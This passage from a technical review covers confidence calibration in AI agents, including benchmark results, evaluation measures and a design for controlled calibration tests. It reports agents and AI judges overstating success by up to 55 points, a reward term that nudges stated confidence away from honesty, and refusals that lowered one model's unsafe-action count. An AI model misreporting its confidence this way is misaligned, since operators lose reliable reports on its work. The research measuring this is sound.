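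Coding tasks provide some independent support. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, only half of the episodes contained a switch, with an average of 2.1. Stated confidence was more informative halfway through than in search tasks, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, and reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily change direction after a search, which alters nothing, whereas a command may alter files that later steps depend on. Early progress would then predict the outcome better in coding tasks. The two kinds of task differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

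### Restarting or intervening midway

An operator can use an agent's confidence to correct it during an episode or to decide afterwards whether to try again. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, designed a method for correcting the agent during an episode. At each step, the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts. If its confidence is below a threshold, it uses that explanation to reconsider the action, generates several alternatives and favours those that it is confident in and that are consistent with one another. The method raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and from 29.3% to 42.9% on a simulated shopping site (WebShop).

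Li and colleagues compared it with the restart method from *BrowseConf*, which lets the agent finish, then starts again if the agent's final confidence is below 90%. Each new attempt includes a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong, and the agent gets up to ten attempts. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks.

The quality of the warning signal at each point helps explain the result. Suppose an operator predicts failure whenever confidence is below 90%. Applied halfway through, this rule flags nearly every episode. It catches 96% of failures, but only 64% of flagged episodes fail, compared with 62% of all episodes. Applied at the end, it catches 76% of failures, and 88% of flagged episodes fail.

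These experiments don't show that restarting is better in general. The two methods differ in more than timing, because a restart also clears the context and rules out one answer. The experiments also didn't test random restarts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using confidence and how much from having several attempts. They cover only research tasks, in which the agent can start again without undoing anything.

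Reconsidering an action can also distort confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that reflection often raised confidence more in failed episodes than in successful ones, partly because the agent produced arguments for a plausible but wrong plan. If an agent has to keep reconsidering until its confidence passes a threshold, passing it becomes weaker evidence that the plan is good.

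Early in an episode, a second model that checks for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches, may give better warnings than the agent's own confidence. In an illustrative test on GLM-4.7's BrowseComp episodes, the second model's AUROC halfway through was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

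### Coding tasks before, during and after

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, obtained a less favourable result for final confidence. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires substantial changes to existing software. Three models attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success:

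- **Before the attempt**, it saw the task and could read the existing code.
- **During the attempt**, it saw the steps so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the episode.
- **After the attempt**, it saw the task and the proposed changes, and could read the modified code.
- **In a second review after the attempt**, it had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

The judging agent couldn't run tests at any stage. The table gives its mean estimate and AUROC, with each model's actual success rate in the heading.

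| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex (35%): estimate | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro (22%): estimate | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%): estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| At 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| At 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| At 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
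| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |

Gemini's ordinary review predicted 77% success when the true rate was 22%. All three models had a higher AUROC before the attempt than in the ordinary review afterwards, although the judge had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards.

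Confidence fell during the attempt, then jumped once the changes were complete. Claude, the judge, gave an estimate of 17% late in the attempt, which was 10 points too low, and 61% after it, which was 34 points too high. Estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the decline did little to distinguish them. Confidence probably followed this pattern because work looks bad until it is finished and then looks plausible, whether or not it is right. In one task, the judge gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to guess the name of an external setting. It gave 82% after seeing tidy, plausible code, but the code failed.

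Telling the judge to look for bugs lowered ECE for every model. GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount on working and failing changes, so the instruction did little to help it tell them apart. Ordinary recalibration reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the bug-search instruction. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failing changes, which would be an improvement in judgement, but neither difference was statistically significant.

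Even after the bug search, the estimates were less accurate than a constant prediction would have been. Predicting Claude's average success rate of 27% for every task would produce a Brier score of about 0.20 (lower is better), while Claude's best score in the study was 0.26.

### Whether the two studies conflict

In both studies, confidence was a weak predictor at earlier stages and far too high when the work was finished, by 34 points for the research agents and by 34 to 55 points in the ordinary code reviews. The studies differed in AUROC at the end, which averaged 0.85 in one and was between 0.51 and 0.58 in the other. Sampling error can't easily account for such a large difference.

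Coding alone doesn't explain the weak results either, since agents on Terminal-Bench reached 0.79 to 0.87. Those agents rated their own work after running commands and reading the output, whereas the judges on SWE-bench Pro reviewed someone else's changes without running anything. Separate judges can do well on research tasks, though. The monitor that looked for failed searches reached 0.81 by the end of GLM-4.7's episodes. The weak results therefore come from combining a separate judge with a software task.

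More recently, *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models were unreliable judges of whether an episode had succeeded, even when they could read all of it. The episodes came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 working on software repair, office workflows and tasks that require specialised skills. Two other models read each complete episode, including the tool output, and stated the probability that it had succeeded. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.66, and their ECE was between 0.18 and 0.58.

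One reason may be that a research answer is easier to check from the text than software is. If a web page matches every clue in the question, the answer is probably right, but software can look correct and still fail a test that the judge never sees. Some research episodes may also run out of steps without a credible answer, and those failures would be easy to recognise. To settle this, researchers would need to have the acting agent and a separate judge rate the same finished episodes on both kinds of task.

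The two studies suggest that a research agent's final confidence is useful for choosing which questions to retry, but not as a literal probability. For code reviewed without running tests, however, the final estimate may be no better than one made before the work began.

### How episode length can imitate good judgement

Failed episodes often last longer than successful ones because the agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. This can make a useless confidence score look informative. In an invented example, every success takes 5 steps and every failure takes 30. An agent starts with high confidence and lowers it by one point at each step, regardless of what happens. If an evaluator pools all steps and compares those from successful episodes with those from failed ones, AUROC is 0.92. If the evaluator compares only steps with the same step number, AUROC is 0.5.

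Hathidara separates real foresight from this effect by changing which steps the evaluator may compare:

- **Pooled AUROC** compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one. Easy tasks, promising attempts and episode length can all raise it.
- **Between-task AUROC** gives every step the average confidence for its task. It measures whether the agent knows which tasks it tends to solve.
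- **Within-task AUROC** compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't affect it.
- **Depth-matched AUROC** also requires the two steps to have the same number. The position in the episode can't help either, which leaves only the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

If $M$ is the set of tasks with at least one success and one failure, and $c_s^+$ and $c_s^-$ are the confidences from the successful and failed attempts at task $s$, the within-task measure is

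$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s \in M} \text{AUROC}(c_s^{+}, c_s^{-})$$

The table reports these measures for a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld. The second column replaces confidence with a score that simply decreases as the step number increases. The third column shows results for the agent after one version of the training described below.

| Comparison | Untrained agent | Step number alone | Trained agent |
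|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.83 | – | 0.86 |
| Within-task, all steps | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.61 | – | 0.59 |
| Depth-matched, all steps | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Over all steps, the step count predicted success better than the agent's confidence did, both across tasks and within them. The untrained agent's pooled score of 0.74 is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Its depth-matched score of 0.63 suggests that it had some, though only 20 of the 128 tasks had both a success and a failure.

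The same problem appeared in a separate test on recorded episodes from three environments. A simple model that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and 0.80 in WebShop. The trained agent's confidence scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, in the same order. When Hathidara removed the part of confidence explained by step number and output length, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent was close to chance.

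Calibration figures also depend on episode length. The agent succeeded in 20.1% of its ALFWorld episodes, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful episodes. That would happen if failures ran to the 30-step limit and successes took about seven steps. An agent that always gave itself a 20% chance of success would be calibrated on average over episodes but overconfident by 14 points on average over steps.

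*Last Step Matters* partly avoids this problem by comparing episodes at the same share of their length. However, the halfway point may be step 10 in a short success and step 40 in a long failure, so the two histories can still look very different. The final AUROC of 0.85 also mixes differences between questions with differences between attempts at the same question. Li and colleagues don't report how well the number of steps alone would predict failure, so some of that score could come from agents giving low confidence after long searches.

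### Training confidence on the outcome of the episode

Hathidara trained agents to predict the outcome of the whole attempt. In each of 120 rounds, the agent tried four tasks six times each and stated its confidence at every step that the episode would succeed. The outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then served as the label for every step of that attempt. In the basic version, a step with confidence $c$ earned

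$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 + 0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$$

plus 0.2 for giving the confidence in the required format. The training compared both this reward and the outcome of the attempt with the average for the six attempts, and reinforced steps that did better.

The last term in the formula discourages the agent from using only 0% and 100%, but it also makes the reward slightly dishonest. If the true chance of success is $p$, the confidence with the highest expected reward is

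$$c^* = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

For a step with a 5.7% chance, that is about 18%. The trained agent's mean confidence was 16%, so the reward may explain much of the remaining overconfidence.

In ALFWorld, four versions of the reward lowered ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no clear change in the success rate. Much of the improvement came from the agents learning that success was rare. Their mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always gave 5.7% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

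The agents learned more than the average success rate. AUROC over the first three steps, where the step number doesn't help predict success, rose by 0.05 to 0.10. The most confident tenth of these early steps led to success 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training. At the first step, before the environment had responded, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

This improvement came from recognising hard tasks sooner. Within the same task, the trained agents showed no reliable gain in telling successful attempts from failed ones. In TextWorld, within-task AUROC improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, but Hathidara couldn't rule out that the agent had only become more consistent in stating a number. An agent that recognises hard tasks can hand them to a person at the outset. Deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start another requires predicting whether that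 attempt will succeed, and the evidence that agents can do this is much weaker.

Training can also make token entropy a worse measure of confidence. In WebShop, the untrained agent's token entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81, much better than its stated confidence did. After the agent was trained on recorded episodes, the AUROC for entropy fell to 0.43, slightly worse than chance, because the agent gave high probability to its chosen tokens even in episodes that failed. An operator who relied on token probabilities before training would need to test them again afterward.

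### Combining step confidences

An agent that reports confidence at each of $T$ steps leaves its operator with $T$ numbers and one decision. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* compares three ways to turn the confidences $c_1, \dots, c_T$ into a single figure:

$$C_{\text{last}} = c_T, \qquad C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad C_{\text{min}} = \min_t c_t$$

Using the last confidence value assumes that the final judgement summarises everything before it, while using the minimum assumes that an episode is only as reliable as its least certain step. The paper also describes the product of all the confidences as the chance that no step contains a critical error. This product has the same weaknesses as the earlier compounding calculation.

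In the search for Bartels, the overall confidence depends heavily on how the agent's seven ratings are combined: the last step gives 95%, the mean 74%, the minimum 55% and the product 11%. The agent found the right answer, but its doubts about searches it had abandoned still lower the minimum and the product.

The table shows the results for an ordinary agent with no reflection or other correction.

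| Combination | ALFWorld: ECE | ALFWorld: AUROC | WebShop: ECE | WebShop: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Mean | 0.286 | 0.783 | 0.342 | 0.758 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0.667 | 0.329 | 0.608 |

The last confidence was by far the best at separating successes from failures. The minimum had the worst AUROC but the lowest ECE, probably because the agents were overconfident and taking the minimum lowers the figure. An operator with labelled episodes could usually do better by recalibrating the last confidence, which keeps its AUROC, than by using the minimum. The research agents in *Last Step Matters* show the same order, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for the last confidence, 0.71 for the mean and 0.69 for the minimum.

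A program can also learn the combination from past episodes. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, the inputs are 48 features of the token probabilities. They describe how confidence changes from step to step, how stable it is within each step, what it looks like at the start and end, and how long the episode is. With these features in a vector $\mathbf{x}$, the estimate is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

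where labelled episodes set the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. One version sets many of the weights to zero and keeps only the most useful features. Such a simple model suits the small datasets available, which had at most 500 episodes each.

| Method | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: ECE | Humanity's Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
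| Last step's token probabilities | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| All steps' token probabilities | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Learned combination | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.686 to 0.031 while AUROC rose by only 0.04. The method learned the agent's low success rate but still barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Because the features include the number of steps, some of the gain in AUROC may come from episode length.

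The learned weights don't always work on new tasks. A model trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on another set of factual questions, slightly better than a model trained on that set directly. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a model trained for that task. A model trained on seven other datasets together had a lower ECE on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142), but its AUROC was also lower (0.647 compared with 0.686).

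King and colleagues combine confidence in claims rather than steps, without using labelled episodes. A model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the change causes no new defects". It finds the relevant evidence in the record, rates its confidence in each claim separately and multiplies the ratings. An abandoned search doesn't lower the overall confidence unless it bears on one of the claims. With Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, ECE was between 0.09 and 0.13 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 when the same model gave a single rating.

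Multiplication seems to account for much of that improvement. On development data, listing the claims but asking for one overall rating gave an ECE of 0.35, while rating the claims separately and multiplying the ratings gave 0.10. Multiplying lowers the estimate, which helps when the original ratings are too high. The method still doesn't consistently identify which episodes failed. Its AUROC on the three benchmarks ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and on software repair it was lower than for the single rating (0.57 compared with 0.66).

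### Share completed, step number and context length

An agent's confidence during an episode can be plotted against the step number, the number of tokens in its history, or the fraction of the episode completed. Suppose an agent adds 1,500 tokens to its context at each step. One episode succeeds after 20 steps, and another fails after 80. Halfway through, the first is at step 10 with 15,000 tokens of history, and the second is at step 40 with 60,000.

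| Variable | Available during the episode? | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share completed | No, because the final length is unknown | It puts short and long histories at the same point |
| Step number | Yes | Later steps include only the episodes that haven't finished |
| Tokens in context | Yes | Tool outputs vary in length, and a summary can shrink the history |

The share of an episode completed is useful for studying past episodes, but a live monitor can't apply a rule such as "ignore confidence until 90% of the episode is over" because it doesn't know when the episode will end. It can use the step number, but the mix of tasks still running changes as episodes finish. The same problem affected the fits of agents' failure rates.

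Of the three variables, context length is the closest to what the experiments with unrelated text varied, and it can change independently of the other two. For example, opening one long document may add more tokens than ten short searches, and compaction shortens the context while the step number keeps rising.

None of these studies varied the three independently. In the episodes Li and colleagues recorded, the agent's context grew as it took more steps, but so did the evidence it had found. Its final confidence may have improved because of that evidence, despite the longer context.

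## Building a calibration test with controlled load

A controlled test can separate the effects of context length, distractors, tools and earlier steps. It gives a model the same items with and without load and changes one part of the load at a time. The procedure below combines methods from published experiments, most of which measured accuracy. No study appears to have run the whole procedure while measuring the model's confidence. The cited experiments haven't tested the steps labelled as inferences.

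1. Choose items whose answers a program can check, with a mix of easy and hard ones.
2. Run every item clean, with only the task and the tools it needs in the context.
3. Run the same items with one part of load added: length, one type of distractor, more tools or earlier steps.
4. Run them with the parts combined.
5. Ask for confidence in the same words, on the same scale and at the same point every time.
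6. Repeat every run, and run the whole clean condition twice to see how far results differ by chance.
7. Record refusals and technical failures separately from wrong answers.
8. Compare clean and loaded results item by item, and calculate margins of error by task rather than by answer or step.

### Choosing the items

The grading program needs the answer, but the model should have no way to look it up. A search tool can let the model find the answer, which may have happened when models searched for climate scientists' confidence labels.

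A model may also know the answer from training. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, checks for this by running each item in four conditions: without evidence, with the evidence alone, with the evidence inside the full context, and with passages from a search method. If the scores are $S_{\text{none}}$ without evidence, $S_{\text{alone}}$ with the evidence alone and $S_c$ in context $c$, the share of the evidence's benefit that survives in that context is

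$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{alone}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Two models can both score 60% with the full context even if one scores 10% without the evidence and the other 50%. The ratio only makes sense if the evidence raises the score. In a calibration test, the run without evidence would show which items the model already knows. Results on those items belong in a separate group, because distractors can presumably do less damage when the model doesn't need the context.

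The items also need a range of difficulty. If a model gets every clean item right, there are no wrong answers to compare and AUROC is undefined. Very low accuracy also makes calibration scores hard to interpret. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested calibration in several languages, and Llama 3's results on Chinese questions had the worst ECE of any language (0.42) but one of the better Brier scores (0.20). Moderate confidence on answers that are nearly all wrong produces this combination. The paper advises against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance. A short pilot can find load levels that keep accuracy well above chance and well below 100%.

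### Changing one part of load at a time

The levels in this table are examples, and the combination as a whole is an inference.

| Part of load | Example levels | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 extra tokens | Type of filler, tools, place of the task |
| Distractor type | Unrelated, on topic but useless, misleading | Number of documents, token count, position |
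| Number of tools | 5, 20 and 100 | Total tokens, and the right tool always on the list |
| Step position | Item comes after 0, 10 or 40 recorded steps | Total tokens, and what the steps contain |

Step position is the hardest variable to isolate, because more steps usually mean more text. An evaluator can give the model a recorded history of either 10 long steps or 40 short ones, with the same total number of tokens. The history should label earlier answers as the model's own in every condition or in none, since that label affected how likely Gemma was to change its answer.

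The position of the evidence also matters. *Mixing Matters* (2026), a study of how models use evidence at different points in a long input, recommends reporting results for every position tested, keeping the distractors fixed while moving the evidence, and trying more than one prompt.

Testing the parts together can reveal effects that separate tests miss. For example, if long text alone widens the overconfidence gap by 4 points, misleading passages alone widen it by 6, and both together widen it by 17, the extra 7 points come from the combination. Testing every combination of four parts at two levels each takes 16 conditions, or 32,000 runs with 400 items and five repeats. A smaller design with a clean condition, each part alone, and all four together takes 12,000 runs. It shows whether the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, but not which parts interact.

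### Filler and control prompts

Comparing distractor types requires contexts that differ only in the distractor. *RINI* (2026) uses three versions of a context in which one document is neutral filler, covers the same subject without settling the question, or contains the decisive evidence. The number of documents, the length limit, the document's position and the surrounding material stay the same.

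Filler text taken from other tasks can mislead a model. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model a problem along with solutions to unrelated problems, in a prompt of nearly 19,000 tokens. Accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 29.1% in a short prompt without any solutions. In 104 of the 192 wrong replies, the model's answer matched one from the unrelated solutions. The filler was partly acting as a distractor, so a test using it would overestimate the effect of length. Evaluators can detect this problem by checking whether wrong answers match answers in the filler.

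A long prompt can also push a model towards a particular answer regardless of the evidence. Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, separates this push from the effect of the evidence with a method called matched-prior subtraction. The model answers a yes-or-no logic question twice. One prompt contains the premises among irrelevant text. The control prompt has the same length, format and distractors, but the content of the premises is gone. Any preference for "yes" in the control can't come from the evidence. If $P$ is the probability of "yes" with the premises and $P_0$ the probability in the control, one way to express the influence of the evidence is

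$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} - \ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$$

In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% in both a short and a long prompt. The short control gives 50%, so $\Delta$ is 1.39. The long control gives 75%, so $\Delta$ is only 0.29. The model looks equally sure in both prompts, but its confidence in the long one mostly reflects a preference for "yes".

Sainath tested three open models and found that many apparent failures of logic were errors in this final decision. Simple corrections to the decision rule raised accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several types of inference, even in the condition meant to be easiest. The correction needed depended on whether the premises were at the front, in the middle, at the end or scattered through the text. A single correction would therefore be wrong for some long prompts, and a single recalibration of confidence may be too.

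The control prompt, which omits the evidence, can also be used to test calibration, although this use is an inference. The evaluator asks for an answer and a confidence level with and without the evidence. If the model states 90% confidence with the evidence and 88% without it, its confidence mostly reflects something other than the evidence, such as how familiar the question looks. But if the model can answer the question from memory, high confidence without the evidence may be justified.

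### Asking for confidence

Asking a model for its confidence can change how it does the task. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), a model reasoned for a median of 964 tokens with a neutral prompt, but only 280 with an instruction about the form of its output. Mentioning confidence in the initial instructions might shorten the reasoning similarly. Asking for it in a separate message, after the model has given its final answer, avoids this.

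In an agent episode, a confidence question asked at one step becomes part of the context for the next. To avoid this, the evaluator can copy the context at that step, ask the question in the copy and then discard the copy, so the real episode continues unaffected. Both precautions are inferences, but they are easy to check by running some items without any confidence question and comparing accuracy.

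Changing the confidence scale between clean and loaded runs could produce a false effect of load. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. In these six models and a seventh, confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the 0 to 100 scale. The gain was often small, and either scale will do if it stays the same across runs.

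Dai and Wang described the bottom of the scale as "no confidence" and the top as "absolute certainty". That wording doesn't make clear that 70 should mean a 70% chance of being right, which is the meaning used to calculate ECE. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct fits ECE better. In an agent test, the question should also specify what the model is rating, such as the last action or the whole task.

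Token probabilities are worth saving whenever the provider exposes them, because they can change differently from stated confidence. Evaluators can add the same-trace test from *Reasoning Shift* to find out whether load changed the confidence rating or the reasoning behind it.

### Repeats, refusals and failed runs

Repeated runs show how much a result varies when nothing has changed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Repeats reduce only the second part. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond about five repeats,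 adding new questions is usually more useful than adding more repeats. Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance.

Running the clean condition twice directly checks the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. It also includes changes with a known effect, to confirm that the test can detect real effects. For calibration, the evaluator could add 10 points to a copy of the recorded confidences (an inference). If the analysis finds an effect between the two clean runs, or misses the 10 points, the loaded results can't be trusted.

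Refusals should be recorded separately because the test environment can cause them. *ClawsBench* (2026) ran agents in simulated email, calendar and document services. In one agent framework, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs after reading a warning from the simulated service that "Authentication is disabled", but in another framework it carried on after the same warning. Those refusals helped give it the lowest rate of unsafe actions. *ClawsBench* reports both how often agents completed tasks safely and how often they acted unsafely, so readers can distinguish a careful agent from one that did nothing.

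The record should distinguish at least four outcomes: right, wrong, refused and technically failed. Technical failures include timeouts, unreadable confidence values and inputs that exceed the model's limit. Dropping them can distort the comparison, just as dropping refusals can.

### Three environments that already control load

Three agent benchmarks published in 2026 can supply the test items and the load. They score only whether the model succeeds, so the confidence questions in the last row of the table are inferences.

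| | LOCA-bench | AgentLongBench | AgentCE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Size of the environment, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens | Length of a recorded history, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, and the form of tool output | Number of decisions, misleading options and tool failures |
| What stays the same | Task instructions, tools for each task and grading rules | The history every model reads | Grid size, 25 options per decision, one right solution |
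| What changes with load | Amount of work and reading | The questions, and how far apart the evidence is | Difficulty |
| Where to ask for confidence | After the agent finishes | After each answer | After each decision and at the end |

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) uses 15 realistic office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and emails. A generator adds courses, announcements, messages or products until the information an agent would need to read reaches one of seven lengths, while the task instructions stay the same. Each task has five versions at each length, which makes 75 runs per length and 525 in total. The benchmark has 280 tools, but each task uses a fixed subset, so the number of tools doesn't vary within a task. An evaluator could vary it by adding tools from other tasks.

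The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show why the nominal length isn't the same as the load on the model.

| Environment size (tokens) | GPT-5.2: success | GPT-5.2: tokens per episode | GPT-5.2: tool calls | Claude Opus 4.5: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 72.0% | 22,000 | 23.8 | 96.0% |
| 32,000 | 60.0% | 50,000 | 38.4 | 84.0% |
| 64,000 | 52.0% | 82,000 | 41.1 | 65.3% |
| 128,000 | 38.7% | 141,000 | 48.2 | 34.0% |
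| 256,000 | 21.3% | 158,000 | 42.4 | 14.7% |

The environment doubled in size between the last two rows, but GPT-5.2's episodes grew by only 12% and it made fewer tool calls. Zeng and colleagues describe agents that read the first 100 products of a longer catalogue, found no match and stopped. A larger environment therefore adds work as well as text, and some agents don't finish that work. An evaluator should record how many tokens the agent actually read and how many steps it took.

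The longest settings also exceed some models' context limits. The benchmark then drops the oldest text, so those runs test missing information rather than load. AUROC is also hard to estimate at the extremes, because Claude failed only 3 of the 75 runs at 8,000 tokens and Kimi K2 Thinking succeeded in only 2 at 256,000. Lengths between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens suit more models. The evaluator can ask the agent for the probability that the task succeeded after the agent has finished and the grading script has checked the files and databases, so that the question cannot affect the outcome.

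*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every tested model the same history, so differences in how the models would act don't affect the comparison. The history is a program's recording of a simulated agent playing a guessing game with tools, and the models only answer questions about it. It has 800 questions with exact answers at each context length, and a confidence question would be easy to add after each one. However, the benchmark can't test how a model judges its own work.

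The histories come in two forms of similar total length. The concise form has short tool outputs and hundreds of rounds of the game, while the verbose form has outputs containing long lists and far fewer rounds. This provides a ready-made comparison of many short steps with fewer long ones. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 47.3% of questions about the game's feedback in the concise form and 68.2% in the verbose form. On questions about tool output, it did better in the concise form, answering 36.0% correctly compared with 25.3% in the verbose form.

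Fang and colleagues link these differences to how much text a model has to cross to collect the evidence, which was about 500 tokens for the easiest of the four groups and 11,400 for the hardest. Total length was the same, so a calibration test should report this distance as well as total length. The mix of questions also shifts slightly between lengths, so comparisons within one question type are safer than overall averages.

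Another version of *AgentLongBench* replaces the names of real Pokémon characters and their attributes with codes but keeps the same logic. GPT-4.1 identified the hidden character in roughly 30% to 40% of the shorter histories with real names, but nearly all models scored close to zero with codes. Asking models for their confidence in both versions would probably show whether familiar names make them more confident than their accuracy warrants.

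*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a planning puzzle with adjustable length and difficulty. The agent fills between 1 and 21 empty cells in a 35-cell grid, for example by choosing courses for a timetable. Each empty cell has 25 options. One is right, some break a rule for that cell, and the decoys obey the cell's rule but break a rule for the whole grid. Up to 25 decoys replace easier wrong options, so adding decoys doesn't change the number of options. Scores fell as decoys increased, so the number of decoys changes the puzzle's difficulty, as intended.

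Each cell has one right option, so the evaluator can score the agent's confidence in a single decision as well as in the finished grid, and directly test how confidence in individual steps combines over an episode. However, the agent has a tool that checks whether the grid obeys the overall rules. An agent whose grid has just passed every check has good reason to report nearly 100% confidence, so the evaluator should disable the tool or report results for checked and unchecked grids separately.

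The benchmark can also make tool calls fail at random 10% or 30% of the time. Even the lower rate noticeably reduced the scores of the one model tested. The agent can see these failures. We infer that adding silent failures, in which a tool returns a plausible but incomplete list, would test whether agents are more overconfident when they can't see that a tool has failed.

The standard set has only six puzzles, one per subject, for each combination of cells and decoys. That is far too few to measure calibration, but the generator is public, so an evaluator can make more.

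### Calibration error that arises by chance

A perfectly calibrated model rarely has an ECE of exactly zero in a finite test. Suppose that 10 answers each have 50% confidence and each really has a 50% chance of being right. The number of right answers will often be 4 or 6 rather than 5. ECE counts the distance in either direction, so these deviations don't cancel. For $n$ independent answers with true accuracy $p$, the expected gap in a bin is approximately

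$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{acc} - p| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

| Answers in the bin | Expected gap at 50% accuracy | Expected gap at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.10. If all 100 answers have 95% confidence, the expected ECE is about 0.02. Load could therefore raise ECE by spreading a model's confidence over more bins, even if the model stayed perfectly calibrated. Lower accuracy can also raise ECE, because chance variation is greatest when accuracy is near 50%.

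The overconfidence gap doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative errors cancel on average. That makes it a better main measure for small tests, with ECE as a supplement. Changing the number of bins won't remove the bias in ECE, but reporting results for several bin counts helps readers judge it. *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed its results with 5 to 25 bins, and the differences between languages remained. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rose from each bin to the next.

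Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins. Their method learns on one part of the data where confidence is too high or too low, then checks that judgement on the rest. For each held-out answer, let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the learned correction would raise the confidence, $-1$ if it would lower it, and 0 if it would leave it alone. The estimated calibration error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(y_i - c_i)$$

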